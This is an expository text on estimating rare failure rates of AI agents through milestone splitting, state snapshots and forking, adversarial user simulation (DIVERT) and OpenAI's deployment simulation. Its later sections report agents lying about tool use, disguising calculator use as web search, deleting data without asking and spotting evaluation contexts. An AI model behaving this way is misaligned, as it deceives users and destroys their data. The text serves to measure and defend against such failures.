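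In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model a cyberattack by multiplying the success probabilities of its phases, each conditional on the earlier phases. One part of the model allows separate routes, because the attacker can get in either by phishing or by exploiting a vulnerability. The probability of getting in is then 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln). They chose the probabilities themselves as illustrations, so the model shows how to combine routes but not how often an agent takes each one.

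### Stages that start from a substituted state

In splitting, each stage must start from states the agent reached, but Phuong and colleagues used human solutions. Højmark and colleagues instead saved the text of each run that passed a milestone, along with the number of messages it had left, and started the next stage from saved runs drawn at random. Their version is the fixed-effort splitting of the previous section with milestones as levels, although they compare the milestone method with subset simulation. Under ordered grading, their version is unbiased for the same reason as fixed-effort splitting.

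The script task shows how much the starting state can matter. GPT-3.5 passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and all seven solutions looked poor. Continuing from them gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. When the team reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The first milestone's pass rate was 7% in both estimates, so the second's must have risen from one or two percent to about 60%.

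The team suspected that the poor early solutions had biased the next stage's estimate downwards. But an agent that reaches the second milestone on its own does so with solutions like these, so they belong in the estimate. The weakness is that there were only seven, and another 100 runs might have produced a better or worse set. Starting from the human solution removes this variation, but it measures how often the agent would finish after someone else had done the first part well. In other early tests, the team found that human solutions could raise or lower the estimate.

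A pass/fail check at each milestone hides this kind of difference in quality. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its stage-by-stage models. An attacker who leaks identifying information while breaking in might still continue, but with a lower chance of evading defences later. A model that records only whether the break-in succeeded doesn't account for that lower chance.

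Starting each stage from a prepared state can also remove the dependence between stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case with two milestones. A hidden factor is favourable in a fraction r of campaigns, and every attempt in a campaign succeeds if the factor is favourable and fails otherwise. An evaluator who tests each milestone from a fresh prepared state measures a pass rate of r at both and multiplies the two rates to get r². The true probability of passing both is r, because a campaign that passes the first milestone always passes the second. If r is 1%, the estimate is 100 times too low. For an agent, the hidden factor could be a plan it adopts at the start of a run and keeps to.

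Newer models may also behave differently when their history contains text they did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between simple alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster video games, then inserted text in the model's own voice arguing for the option it normally rejects. When the text was inserted into Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model went back to its usual answer in 48.6% of cases. In about a quarter of cases, it did so while identifying the inserted reasoning as its own. Evaluators therefore can't rule out the effect by asking the model whether it noticed the insertion.

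The team also found the effect in agent transcripts, where it depended heavily on the dataset and formatting. In one case, evaluation software had added hidden tags to another model's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages. These experiments did not test milestone estimates, but a golden solution is also inserted text, and a model that does not treat it as its own may continue differently than it would from its own work.

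### The discount in expert best-of-N

Expert best-of-N is a form of importance sampling in which the expert's choices act as the proposal. It replaces the usual weight with 1/(i(i + 1)), which depends only on the action's position i in the list and is at most 1/2.

This distorts the estimate most on easy steps. Suppose the list were long and in random order. If nine in ten actions would make progress, the agent would complete the step 90% of the time without help, but the average discount would be 0.47. If only one in ten would make progress, the average discount would be 0.083, close to the correct value of 0.1. The real list runs from most to least probable, so the exact figures will differ. But an agent's run usually contains many easy steps, and each can nearly halve the estimate. Choosing the first action at all eight steps gives (1/2)^8, or 0.39%, which matches the estimate for the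 doubling task, which has eight milestones.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can turn bits of expert help into a probability. If the agent must also print "hello world" after fixing a bug, its chance of success hardly changes, but the extra step adds at least one bit to the total. Enough trivial steps will give an easy task the same total as a hard one.

The same team tried a replacement method. At each step, the expert counts how many of the sampled actions would make progress, uses that share as the factor for the step, and continues from the best action. The estimates were much closer, averaging 40.5% over the ten tasks. On the freon task the method gave 23.9%, compared with a measured 58% under ordered grading and 91% under outcome grading. The method also starts every later step from a state the expert preferred, which the agent might seldom reach on its own.

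### Later uses of milestones

Google DeepMind continued to recommend milestones in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), to measure gradual progress instead of a single pass or fail. Others use them to find where an agent fails. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which evaluates security agents, checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually didn't get far enough to have any earlier information to reuse, although it had seemed to be bad at reusing it. These uses don't involve multiplying the rates, so the errors described above matter less.

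Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues returned to the probability estimate in October 2026. They asked what a record with no successes implies about an agent that tries many times, and found that the answer depends on what each failed attempt erases. Let p be the pass rate at each of k milestones and B the total number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. For small p and large B, the probability of completing the task is about

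- B p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and
- (Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each one per attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 full attempts at the task succeeds is about 1 in 10 billion. If the agent can instead retry from the last milestone it passed, with 100 attempts in total across all four milestones, its chance of finishing the task is about 4 in a million.

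They then applied the model to the forty failures on "Implement paper". At 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failure resets the agent, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. An agent that works on the same machine for days may be closer to the second case, since files and access it has gained can survive a failed attempt. Both figures assume that pass rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's pass rates in deployment, regardless of what has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the milestone test does not check it.

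Restoring the agent's own states avoids one source of error in that assumption. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this to collect successful trajectories from agents operating desktop software. A planning model proposes the milestones, and each checkpoint stores the state of the software and the agent's context. Independent continuations then start from isolated copies of the checkpoint. Because the system guides the agent on each subtask, milestone pass rates measured this way would not be valid estimates for an agent working alone.

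## Saving and restoring an agent's state so that runs can be forked

Splitting continues runs from states the agent has already reached, so it needs complete copies of those states. One number was enough for the walker on a line, but an agent's state includes the model's context, the files and programs on a machine, and often the state of services that someone else runs.

In 2026 several groups published systems that copy most of this quickly. They built these systems to let agents search for solutions or train on many attempts, but the copy must meet stricter requirements when it is used to estimate a failure rate.

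### What a snapshot has to hold

The table lists the parts of an agent's state that can affect the rest of its run.

| Part of the state | What goes wrong if a fork lacks it |
|---|---|
| The model's context, memory notes and remaining budget | The agent repeats finished work, or has more steps left than the original run had |
| Files, including packages installed outside the project folder | Commands that worked before the snapshot fail after it |
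| Running processes | Servers, debuggers and interpreter sessions disappear with everything they held in memory |
| The clock | Time limits start again, login tokens expire early, scheduled jobs run at the wrong moment |
| Login sessions and network connections | The agent meets an error or a login page that the original run would not have met |
| Remote databases | A fork finds changes that another fork made |
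| Simulated users | The user's replies no longer fit its earlier requests or its hidden instructions |
| Other agents | Messages refer to events that did not happen in this run |

A tester has to restore files and processes from the same moment. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), restoring only the files leaves running programs with the contents of files that no longer exist, and restoring only the processes leaves their memory referring to files that later steps have changed. Some agent programs reset the project folder with Git, a version-control tool, without restoring the processes.

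A tester could instead start again and repeat every earlier action. In the DeltaBox experiments this took 14.2 seconds on average, about half of it spent re-executing commands. It reproduces the state only if each command gives the same result again. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, train agents that operate graphical interfaces on phones and computers. They warn that replayed actions can diverge from the original run because pages load at different speeds and animations follow their own timing.

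In many agent programs, the context includes summaries of long histories, notes in separate files and a count of the steps or minutes left, as well as the conversation. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave its coding agents three hours per attempt on one benchmark. If a fork taken after two hours received a new three-hour limit, slow failures would have more time to happen than in an ordinary run.

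A simulated user is usually another language model with its own context and instructions, so the tester has to save that context too. The same applies to every other agent in the run.

### New randomness after the snapshot

Forks that replay the same random choices add no information, as in the walker example. Random choices occur in several places in an agent run, and the tester has to handle each of them.

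The model normally runs on a separate server, so a fork gets a new response by sending its request again. DeltaBox takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model, and a helper program outside the snapshot keeps the request alive. After a restore, DeltaBox sends the request again. If it gave every fork the stored response, they would all take the same next action. A fixed sampling seed or a cache of earlier responses would have the same effect.

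Restoring a process in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run, also restores the state of its random-number generator, so a simulated flaky service would fail at the same moments in every fork. The tester has to reseed such generators with a different seed in each fork. But choices that the run made before the snapshot must stay the same. If a task generator has already shuffled a list of customers, shuffling it again would give the agent a list that does not match its notes.

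Some sources of randomness are hard to keep separate between forks, even when each fork has its own seed. If a tester starts 64 forks at once on one machine, they may all slow down together and hit the same time limits, which would make their outcomes correlated. The machine would also be under a different load than in an ordinary run.

### Copying files and processes

DeltaBox is fast because only a small part of an agent's state changes from one step to the next. In the software-repair runs that Dong and colleagues measured, a step changed about 12% of process memory on average and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox stores the files in layers. A snapshot freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it for later changes, and a restore selects the layers that were in place when the snapshot was taken. To save the processes, the agent's program makes a frozen copy of itself, which shares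 memory with the original until one of them changes it. A restore makes a new copy from the frozen one. In the background, a Linux tool called CRIU writes the changed memory to disk as a backup.

Frozen copies take up memory, and memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots when nothing limited it. Fixed-effort splitting would need that memory because it keeps its snapshots until a stage ends. DeltaBox can instead discard a frozen copy and restore from disk, which takes 9.29 milliseconds rather than 1.86.

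DeltaBox does not save the sandbox's operating-system kernel or any files outside the task's repository, and forks on one virtual machine share them. If one fork changes a system-wide setting, the next may start with that change in place. Dong and colleagues ran 61 checks on the file layers and all passed, but the checks tested the file system's behaviour, not the agent's.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running container, a set of programs with its own view of files and network. The container runs on gVisor, an ordinary program that does the work of the Linux kernel for the programs inside. Because gVisor keeps the operating system's state in its own memory, TimeTravelContainer can copy everything at once without administrator rights, and the copies share memory until one of them changes it.

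Forking helps most with tools that hold gigabytes of data. For Innovus, a chip-layout program, saving and reloading a session took 86.5 seconds on one design, while a fork took 1.03 seconds. On a larger design the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds, and six diverged copies needed 40.9 GB of memory instead of 62.4 GB. These tests replayed fixed sequences of operations without a language model. In tests of a second program, KLayout, forked and freshly started sessions gave the same layouts, error reports and verdicts. That is good evidence that forking works correctly for a predictable tool, but an agent with live connections has more ways to differ.

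SPROUT does not save memory. Its agents may not leave processes running in the background, so everything that lasts beyond a turn is on disk. After each turn, SPROUT saves the agent's context and any changes made to the disk of its small virtual machine. To restore, it starts a new machine from the saved disk and restarts the tool runtime. The ban on background processes makes this method sound, but it also changes the agent under test. For example, an agent under SPROUT cannot start a background clean-up job, forget it, and have it later delete live data.

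SPROUT takes snapshots only between turns, because within a turn the model has already chosen all its tool calls and a state halfway through has no matching context. In splitting, a run therefore forks at the end of the turn in which it crosses a level. If it fails in that same turn, it has passed all the remaining levels at once.

Chai and colleagues take snapshots with CRIU and Podman, a program that runs containers. The snapshots include the browser's memory and the state of the scripts on a page, which a screenshot would miss. On restore, the system closes existing network connections so that each fork can open its own. Many web pages reconnect without trouble, but an upload in progress is interrupted, unlike in the original run. The team checked that the restored services respond and can produce a screenshot, and compared observations and task scores before and after restoring. They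 state that these checks do not prove that the two states are fully equivalent, or guarantee that they will develop in the same way when outside services or delayed events are involved.

The time to make a copy also depends on how much of the disk it duplicates. In *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a fork took 134 to 143 milliseconds whether the container image was 42 MB or 5.8 GB. A full copy of the largest image took 53 seconds and 8.3 GB of storage, while the fork took about 10 KB. This difference matters a good deal for adaptive splitting, which needs many saved points in each run because it chooses its levels after the runs. At 31 tool calls per run, the average in the Bjarnason experiments, saving a thousand runs after every call would take about 260 TB as full copies of that size. As Shepherd forks, the same saved points would take about 310 MB plus whatever the agents wrote.

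Yu and colleagues write that a Shepherd fork captures files and processes together, while Liu, Wang and colleagues say that Shepherd tracks only the agent's workspace. A tester should check whether Shepherd restores a running process before relying on it to do so.

### Services outside the sandbox

Restoring a copy of a sandbox cannot undo a change on somebody else's server. Yu and colleagues sort an agent's actions by how far Shepherd can reverse them. It can reverse a file change directly and a database write if the developer supplies an undo operation, but it cannot reverse a sent email or a model call.

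*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the snapshot to remote services that can undo changes. In its example, an agent cleans a database and writes a local report of its changes. If a tester restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

Planarian works in four steps.

1. It waits for commands in progress to finish and freezes the container.
2. It saves the processes with CRIU and the files with ZFS, a file system that can record its state without copying data.
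3. It notes the current position in a log of remote calls, then lets the container continue.
4. On a rollback, it undoes every later remote call in reverse order and restores the sandbox.

A proxy between the agent and the service makes it possible to undo the agent's changes. For a database, the proxy saves the affected rows before each change and the keys of the changed rows after it, all within one transaction. This assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

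When Planarian is used for splitting, forks cannot use a service in parallel if it can only undo changes, because they would overwrite each other's data. Parallel forks need a database that can create separate branches of itself, such as Neon or Dolt. Otherwise the tester has to run the forks one after another and roll back between them.

The proxy also rejects any request that it cannot undo. This is sensible in ordinary use, but the failure a tester wants to count may be one of these requests. An agent that tries to send a private file to a stranger receives an error instead, so the estimated rate of this failure is zero however often the agent attempts it.

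For testing, running the remote service inside the sandbox is often simpler. A test database then consists of ordinary files and processes, and a dummy mail server can record messages without sending them. The resulting estimate applies to the test services, which may differ from the real ones in size, speed and permissions.

The table brings the systems together. The groups used different machines and workloads, so the times show orders of magnitude and not a ranking.

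| System | What it copies | Measured cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Processes and repository files | 10.83 ms to save, hidden while the model responds; 1.86 ms to restore | Kernel, files elsewhere, remote services |
| Planarian | Processes, files and an undo log for remote calls | 1% to 3% added to task time | Earlier model context; remote actions with no undo |
| TimeTravelContainer | A whole running container | 1.03 s and 3.01 s per fork on two chip designs | Anything outside the container |
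| SPROUT | Disk and model context | Storage grows with the data written in each turn | Process memory |
| Podman and CRIU for graphical interfaces | Browser memory, processes and files | 2.97 s and 3.21 s to restore, against 15.7 s and 11.3 s to replay ten steps | Open network connections |
| Shepherd | Agent and environment | 134 to 143 ms per fork, about 10 KB | Emails, model calls |

### Why a good fork for search can give a wrong rate

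If restoring an agent's state causes some forks to fail, those failures are counted in the conditional rates that are multiplied to estimate the probability of failure. Restore errors matter less when an agent forks runs to search for working code. The search needs only one good result, and a test suite rejects forks that do not work, so a slightly damaged fork wastes only some computation.

In the earlier example, 1 run in 100 reached administrator rights, and 1 in 1,000 of the continuations from there destroyed data. Suppose that restoring a snapshot breaks something, such as a connection to the backup server, in 1 fork in 1,000, and that the agent's attempt to repair it destroys data. The measured conditional rate and the estimated overall rate both double. A developer who uses the same system for search would probably never notice a fault this rare.

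Errors also multiply across levels. If each restore makes an agent slightly more cautious and lowers the pass rate by 10%, an estimate with seven restored stages is less than half the true value.

Search systems also choose and alter their forks. SPROUT forks only failed attempts, at points that a reviewing model picks after reading the test results, and the reviewer writes the first turn of each new attempt. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a single attempt solved 42.5% of tasks and SPROUT's search solved 85.8%. Without the reviewer's first turn, the search solved 49.6%. All three figures correctly measure how many tasks each procedure solves, but only the 42.5% is the agent's success rate on its own. Splitting requires forking every run that crosses a level, or a random selection of them, and letting the agent choose its own next step.

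When SPROUT collects runs for training, it starts four forks from a run, keeps the first three that finish and cancels the fourth to save waiting time. This could badly distort an estimated failure rate if failures and successes took different amounts of time. Suppose each fork fails 1% of the time. If failing forks always finished last, every group with any failures would lose one of them, and the failure rate among the remaining forks would be about 0.02%, fifty times too low. If failing forks always finished first, the rate would be 1.33%, a third too high.

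Planarian's rollback restores the environment but deliberately keeps the agent's context and adds a description of what happened in earlier attempts. This can help the agent avoid repeating a mistake. If a tester used this rollback to estimate a failure rate, the second fork would start with an account of how the first one failed, a state that no ordinary run reaches. The tester therefore has to restore the saved context as well as the environment.

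### Testing whether restored runs behave like ordinary ones

A tester can check a snapshot system by comparing two groups of runs. The first group runs without interruption. In the second, the tester takes a snapshot of each run at a random step, discards the running copy, restores the snapshot in a fresh environment and lets the run finish. If restoring makes no difference, the two groups should have the same success rate.

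The tester should draw the step number before the run starts. Runs that end before that step stay in the second group, because without them the test would compare mostly long runs with runs of every length. Each restored run should also come from a different original run, because forks of one snapshot are not independent.

A third group, in which the tester takes snapshots but never restores them, is useful. Guo, Chen and colleagues did something like this with agents playing computer games, because they suspected that snapshots alone could change the timing of the frames. The agents scored higher with snapshots they could not use than with no snapshots. So taking a snapshot may affect a run even if nobody restores it, and the tester needs a group without snapshots to detect this.

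The number of runs depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. Let a be the rate in the ordinary group and b the rate in the restored group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

runs. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The table gives some results.

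| Rate in ordinary runs | Rate in restored runs | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |

The test is practical for common outcomes such as task success. It can use fewer runs if the tester lets each original run continue after the snapshot and compares it with its own restored copy, because the two share everything before that point. Even then, the test could miss a small difference. With 1,560 runs in each group and a success rate near 50%, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

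Applying the test to the rare failure itself would leave little reason to use splitting. To detect even a doubling of a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester would need 2.35 million uninterrupted runs. Those runs would contain about 24 failures, enough to estimate the rate directly with a relative error of about 21%.

A better use of the runs is to test the pass rate at each level, which is fairly high by design. When the levels are spaced to give a pass rate of 13.5%, about 2,300 runs in each group can detect a fall to 10.8%, a relative loss of one fifth. A test of that size at a single level would miss a relative loss of one tenth about 70% of the time, so the tester should check several levels and look at the results together. At the deeper levels, almost every run has already been restored several times, so the comparison shows only the effect of one more restore and would miss a fault that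 all the runs picked up earlier.

Some restore faults affect only the runs that are heading toward failure. Suppose the agent can destroy data only while an administrator session is open, and a restore closes the session. Only 1 run in 100 opens one, so the overall success rate barely changes and the test on ordinary outcomes passes. But forks made while a session is open would fail much less often than they should. To check for such faults directly, the tester can list what a failure would depend on, such as a login, a background job or a table on a remote server, and confirm that each is still there after a restore.

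## Failure rates measured by forking conversations

Two projects published in 2026 go back to a point in a saved conversation, insert one new message and look at the outcome. DIVERT, from IBM Research, searches for failures in a customer-service agent. Deployment Simulation, from OpenAI, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after its release. The projects pick conversations and new messages differently, so only OpenAI's method estimates a failure rate.

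### Searching for failures in test conversations

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, tested DIVERT on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions. The agent looks up and changes records through tools, and a program checks whether it did what the task required. The airline domain has 50 tasks and the other two have 114 each.

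For each task, DIVERT works as follows.

1. Run one or more full conversations and save a snapshot of the conversation, the database and the simulated customer before every customer message.
2. Take the saved conversations in rotation. Give a language model the whole transcript and ask which customer message, if changed, would most change what the agent does.
3. Have the model write three replacements for that message. The prompt tells it to keep the customer's goal but to "challenge the agent".
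4. Score how similar in meaning each replacement is to the original, and keep the least similar one.
5. Restore the snapshot, insert the new message and let the conversation run to its end. Later forks can start from this conversation too.

In one airline task, a customer wants a refund and claims to have bought travel insurance, but the airline has no record of it. In the full run, the agent found no insurance and passed the customer to a human, as the policy requires. DIVERT went back to an earlier customer message and replaced it with one that gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent then cancelled the flight.

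The main measure is the number of failed conversations per 100,000 tokens that the agent generates. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the airline agent, four full runs per task gave 16.4 failures per 100,000 tokens. Adding eight forks per task raised this to 19.4, and the number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 40 to 46. The test with forks also used 1.9 million tokens, compared with 715,000 for the test without them. The next table compares tests of the same model with ten runs per task.

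| Domain | Tasks | Tasks with a failure, 10 full runs | Tasks with a failure, 5 full runs and 5 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 42 | 44 |
| Retail | 114 | 90 | 98 |
| Telecom | 114 | 96 | 101 |

Replacing some full runs with forks exposed failures in a few more tasks, mostly because of the new customer messages. Nakash and colleagues compared twelve full runs per task with eight full runs and four forks, and averaged the results over the three domains. When the simulated customer carried on as usual from the chosen point, the number of tasks with a failure fell from 78 to 75, because a fork repeats the history of an earlier run. With challenging messages, the number was 80, and keeping the least similar of three raised it to 81.

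### Why DIVERT does not estimate a failure rate

Failures per 100,000 tokens measures how efficiently a search finds failures, and it can rise while the failure rate stays the same. In the telecom domain, one full run per task gave 15.0 failures per 100,000 tokens, and adding four forks per task doubled this to 30.2. Failure counts calculated from these figures and the token totals put the failure rate at about 50% for full runs and about 52% for forks. The measure doubled because each fork skipped the opening of the conversation and so used about 60% fewer tokens than a full run. In the airline example, the failure rate was 59% for full runs and a little over 60% for forks.

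With one run per task, the agent failed 32 of the 50 airline tasks, and naive Monte Carlo could measure failure rates this high with a few dozen runs. The experiments therefore don't show how well DIVERT finds failures that occur once in 100,000 runs.

Even for a rare failure, the share of forks that fail would not be the overall failure rate. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 gives a false confirmation number and the agent accepts it half the time, so the overall failure rate from this cause is 1 in 2,000. DIVERT may write such a message on its first attempt, and then half of its forks fail. To get from one half to 1 in 2,000, the tester needs to know how often customers write such messages, which DIVERT does not record.

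Importance sampling could in principle make the correction by weighting each new message. But the weight depends on how likely DIVERT was to produce that message, which is hard to calculate because DIVERT draws three messages and keeps the least similar one. The choice of turning point would also need a correction, because the model that chooses it has read the whole transcript, including the ending.

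A weighted estimate would still describe simulated customers, not real ones. Nakash and colleagues had a language model judge customer messages in the airline domain, and it judged that 28.1% of the original messages and 25.3% of the substituted ones did not pursue the purpose of the task. They reasonably conclude that DIVERT's messages are no worse than the originals, but with so many off-purpose messages in both groups, some of the failures may be due more to the simulated customer than to the agent.

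The forks could be used to estimate a failure rate if the tester fixed the forking turn before the conversation started, for example at the third customer message, and let the simulated customer write its usual reply. Each fork would then be an ordinary conversation, and the share that failed would be an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for those tasks. This would avoid rerunning the opening for each fork, but it would find rare failures hardly any faster than full runs.

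### Regenerating replies in real conversations

OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), starts from people's conversations with an earlier model. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent traffic, cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then judges whether the reply shows an unwanted behaviour.

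Averaging over these replies gives a rate because the contexts appear in the sample as often as they appear in use. Let D(h) be the share of traffic with context h, and let p(h) be the probability that the new model's reply to h shows the behaviour. The rate over all traffic is

r = Σ D(h) p(h), summed over all contexts h.

The tester draws a context h from the traffic with probability D(h) and samples one new reply, which shows the behaviour with probability p(h). The overall chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour is therefore r, so the share of such replies in the sample is an unbiased estimate of r. The tester doesn't need to weight the replies or guess which contexts are dangerous.

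The result is a rate per reply. If a conversation has ten replies on average, the expected number of failures per conversation is ten times the rate per reply. The share of conversations with at least one failure may be much smaller than this number, because failures can cluster in the same conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 against about 700,000 of these conversations, which took place after that model's release. The rates apply only to the sampled traffic, which came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data and excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software.

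Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Some involve forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual material, and others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. In one of them, calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results are for this second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

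The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

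OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all 20 behaviours and three releases. The worst errors were about ten times larger. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and chance doesn't explain it. That forecast, 1.7 per 100,000, means about three cases if the simulation used some 200,000 replies, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample. The 95% upper limit for three cases is only about 4.4 per 100,000, far below the actual rate.

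The method did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before and covers only the content categories. In these categories, the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where its prompts produced no violations from any model and so gave no direction.

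It is harder to beat a simpler forecast, which assumes that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. On GPT-5.4, the simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the team's main registered hypothesis failed. Among the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had the better score for 8. A developer would therefore gain most from the simulation when a new model behaves very differently from the last one, which is also when a wrong forecast would do the most damage.

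The same judge model graded the simulated and the real replies. If it wrongly flags harmless replies, the forecast and the rate measured on real replies rise together and still agree, so the comparison tests the simulation but not the judge's accuracy.

Later releases have provided less of a check on the method's forecasts than intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with real use because the simulation software had changed too much in between.

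### Contexts that an older model produced

Deployment Simulation estimates the new model's rate in conversations that an older model helped to write. Users might phrase requests differently for the new model, or its earlier replies might have led the conversation elsewhere. The simulation therefore uses the new model's p(h) but the old D(h).

Williams and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.4 write replies in two sets of conversations, its own and those of GPT-5.2. Only the contexts differed, so any difference in the results comes from them. The largest difference for any behaviour was a factor of about 2.5. The team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations and compared the results with GPT-5.4 in real use. The largest errors appeared in this comparison, including most of the error for calculator hacking. The team suspects that its software for generating replies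 differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and reports that it has since fixed this.

Williams and colleagues warn that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related and that the result may not hold for a model with new tools or abilities. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that.

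The team repeated the simulation with 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. Outside researchers could use such data to rank models roughly, but failure rates estimated from it are much less reliable.

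A new model may also notice that it did not write the earlier replies, as some models did in the experiments on inserted text. To check whether simulated conversations look like tests, the team had GPT-5.2 classify them. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary evaluations. This is good evidence that real contexts make a test harder to recognise. But GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in those conversations, so the check does not cover the usual case, in which one model continues another's text.

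### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's next turn may include hundreds of tool calls, and repeating them could do damage if an unreleased model acts on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 continued trajectories that GPT-5.4 had started, and a copy of GPT-5.4 produced the tool results.

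The simulator had four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that a repeated call gets the result it got the first time, including a service failure
- a container with the code as it stood at that moment, in which it could really run commands that need no network
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real continuation and the simulated one, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own trajectories in this way, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use.

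Passing this test doesn't show that the simulator is right in the situations that lead to rare failures. Suppose it reports a missing backup as present once in 1,000 calls. The detector would almost never flag the error, but an agent that deletes data only when it believes a backup exists would fail more often in the simulation than in reality.

OpenAI has since used this kind of simulation before releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated continuation won 42% of the comparisons with the real one. OpenAI forecast that Sol would take severely unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. It reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI ran more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the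 more serious kinds of misbehaviour, but it has not published a comparison of that forecast with real use.

### Events too rare for the sample

Deployment Simulation samples dangerous and harmless contexts as often as users produce them. A rare failure is therefore as rare in the sample as in use, and the relative error is the same as for naive Monte Carlo. OpenAI gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate it could expect to measure in these experiments. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average, with a relative error of 100%. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

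They suggest sampling dangerous contexts more often and correcting for it afterwards, but they have not tried this yet. Suppose a classifier flags 1 context in 1,000 as risky, and the model fails in 1% of its replies to flagged contexts and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand replies to randomly chosen contexts would contain 0.1 failures on average, while ten thousand replies to flagged contexts would contain about 100. The tester would multiply the failure rate in flagged contexts by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate. This is splitting with a single level, in which the classifier decides which conversations to fork and the tester uses traffic to measure how often flagged contexts occur.

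### From a conditional rate to an overall rate

The same multiplication applies when a tester finds a near miss in an agent's ordinary runs. Suppose that an agent completes 5,000 runs without a failure, but in one of them it comes close to deleting a database. The tester restores a snapshot from that moment and forks it 200 times, and 80 forks delete the database. The conditional failure rate from this state is 80/200, or 40%. The estimate of the overall rate through this state is

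(1/5,000) × (80/200) = 8 in 100,000.

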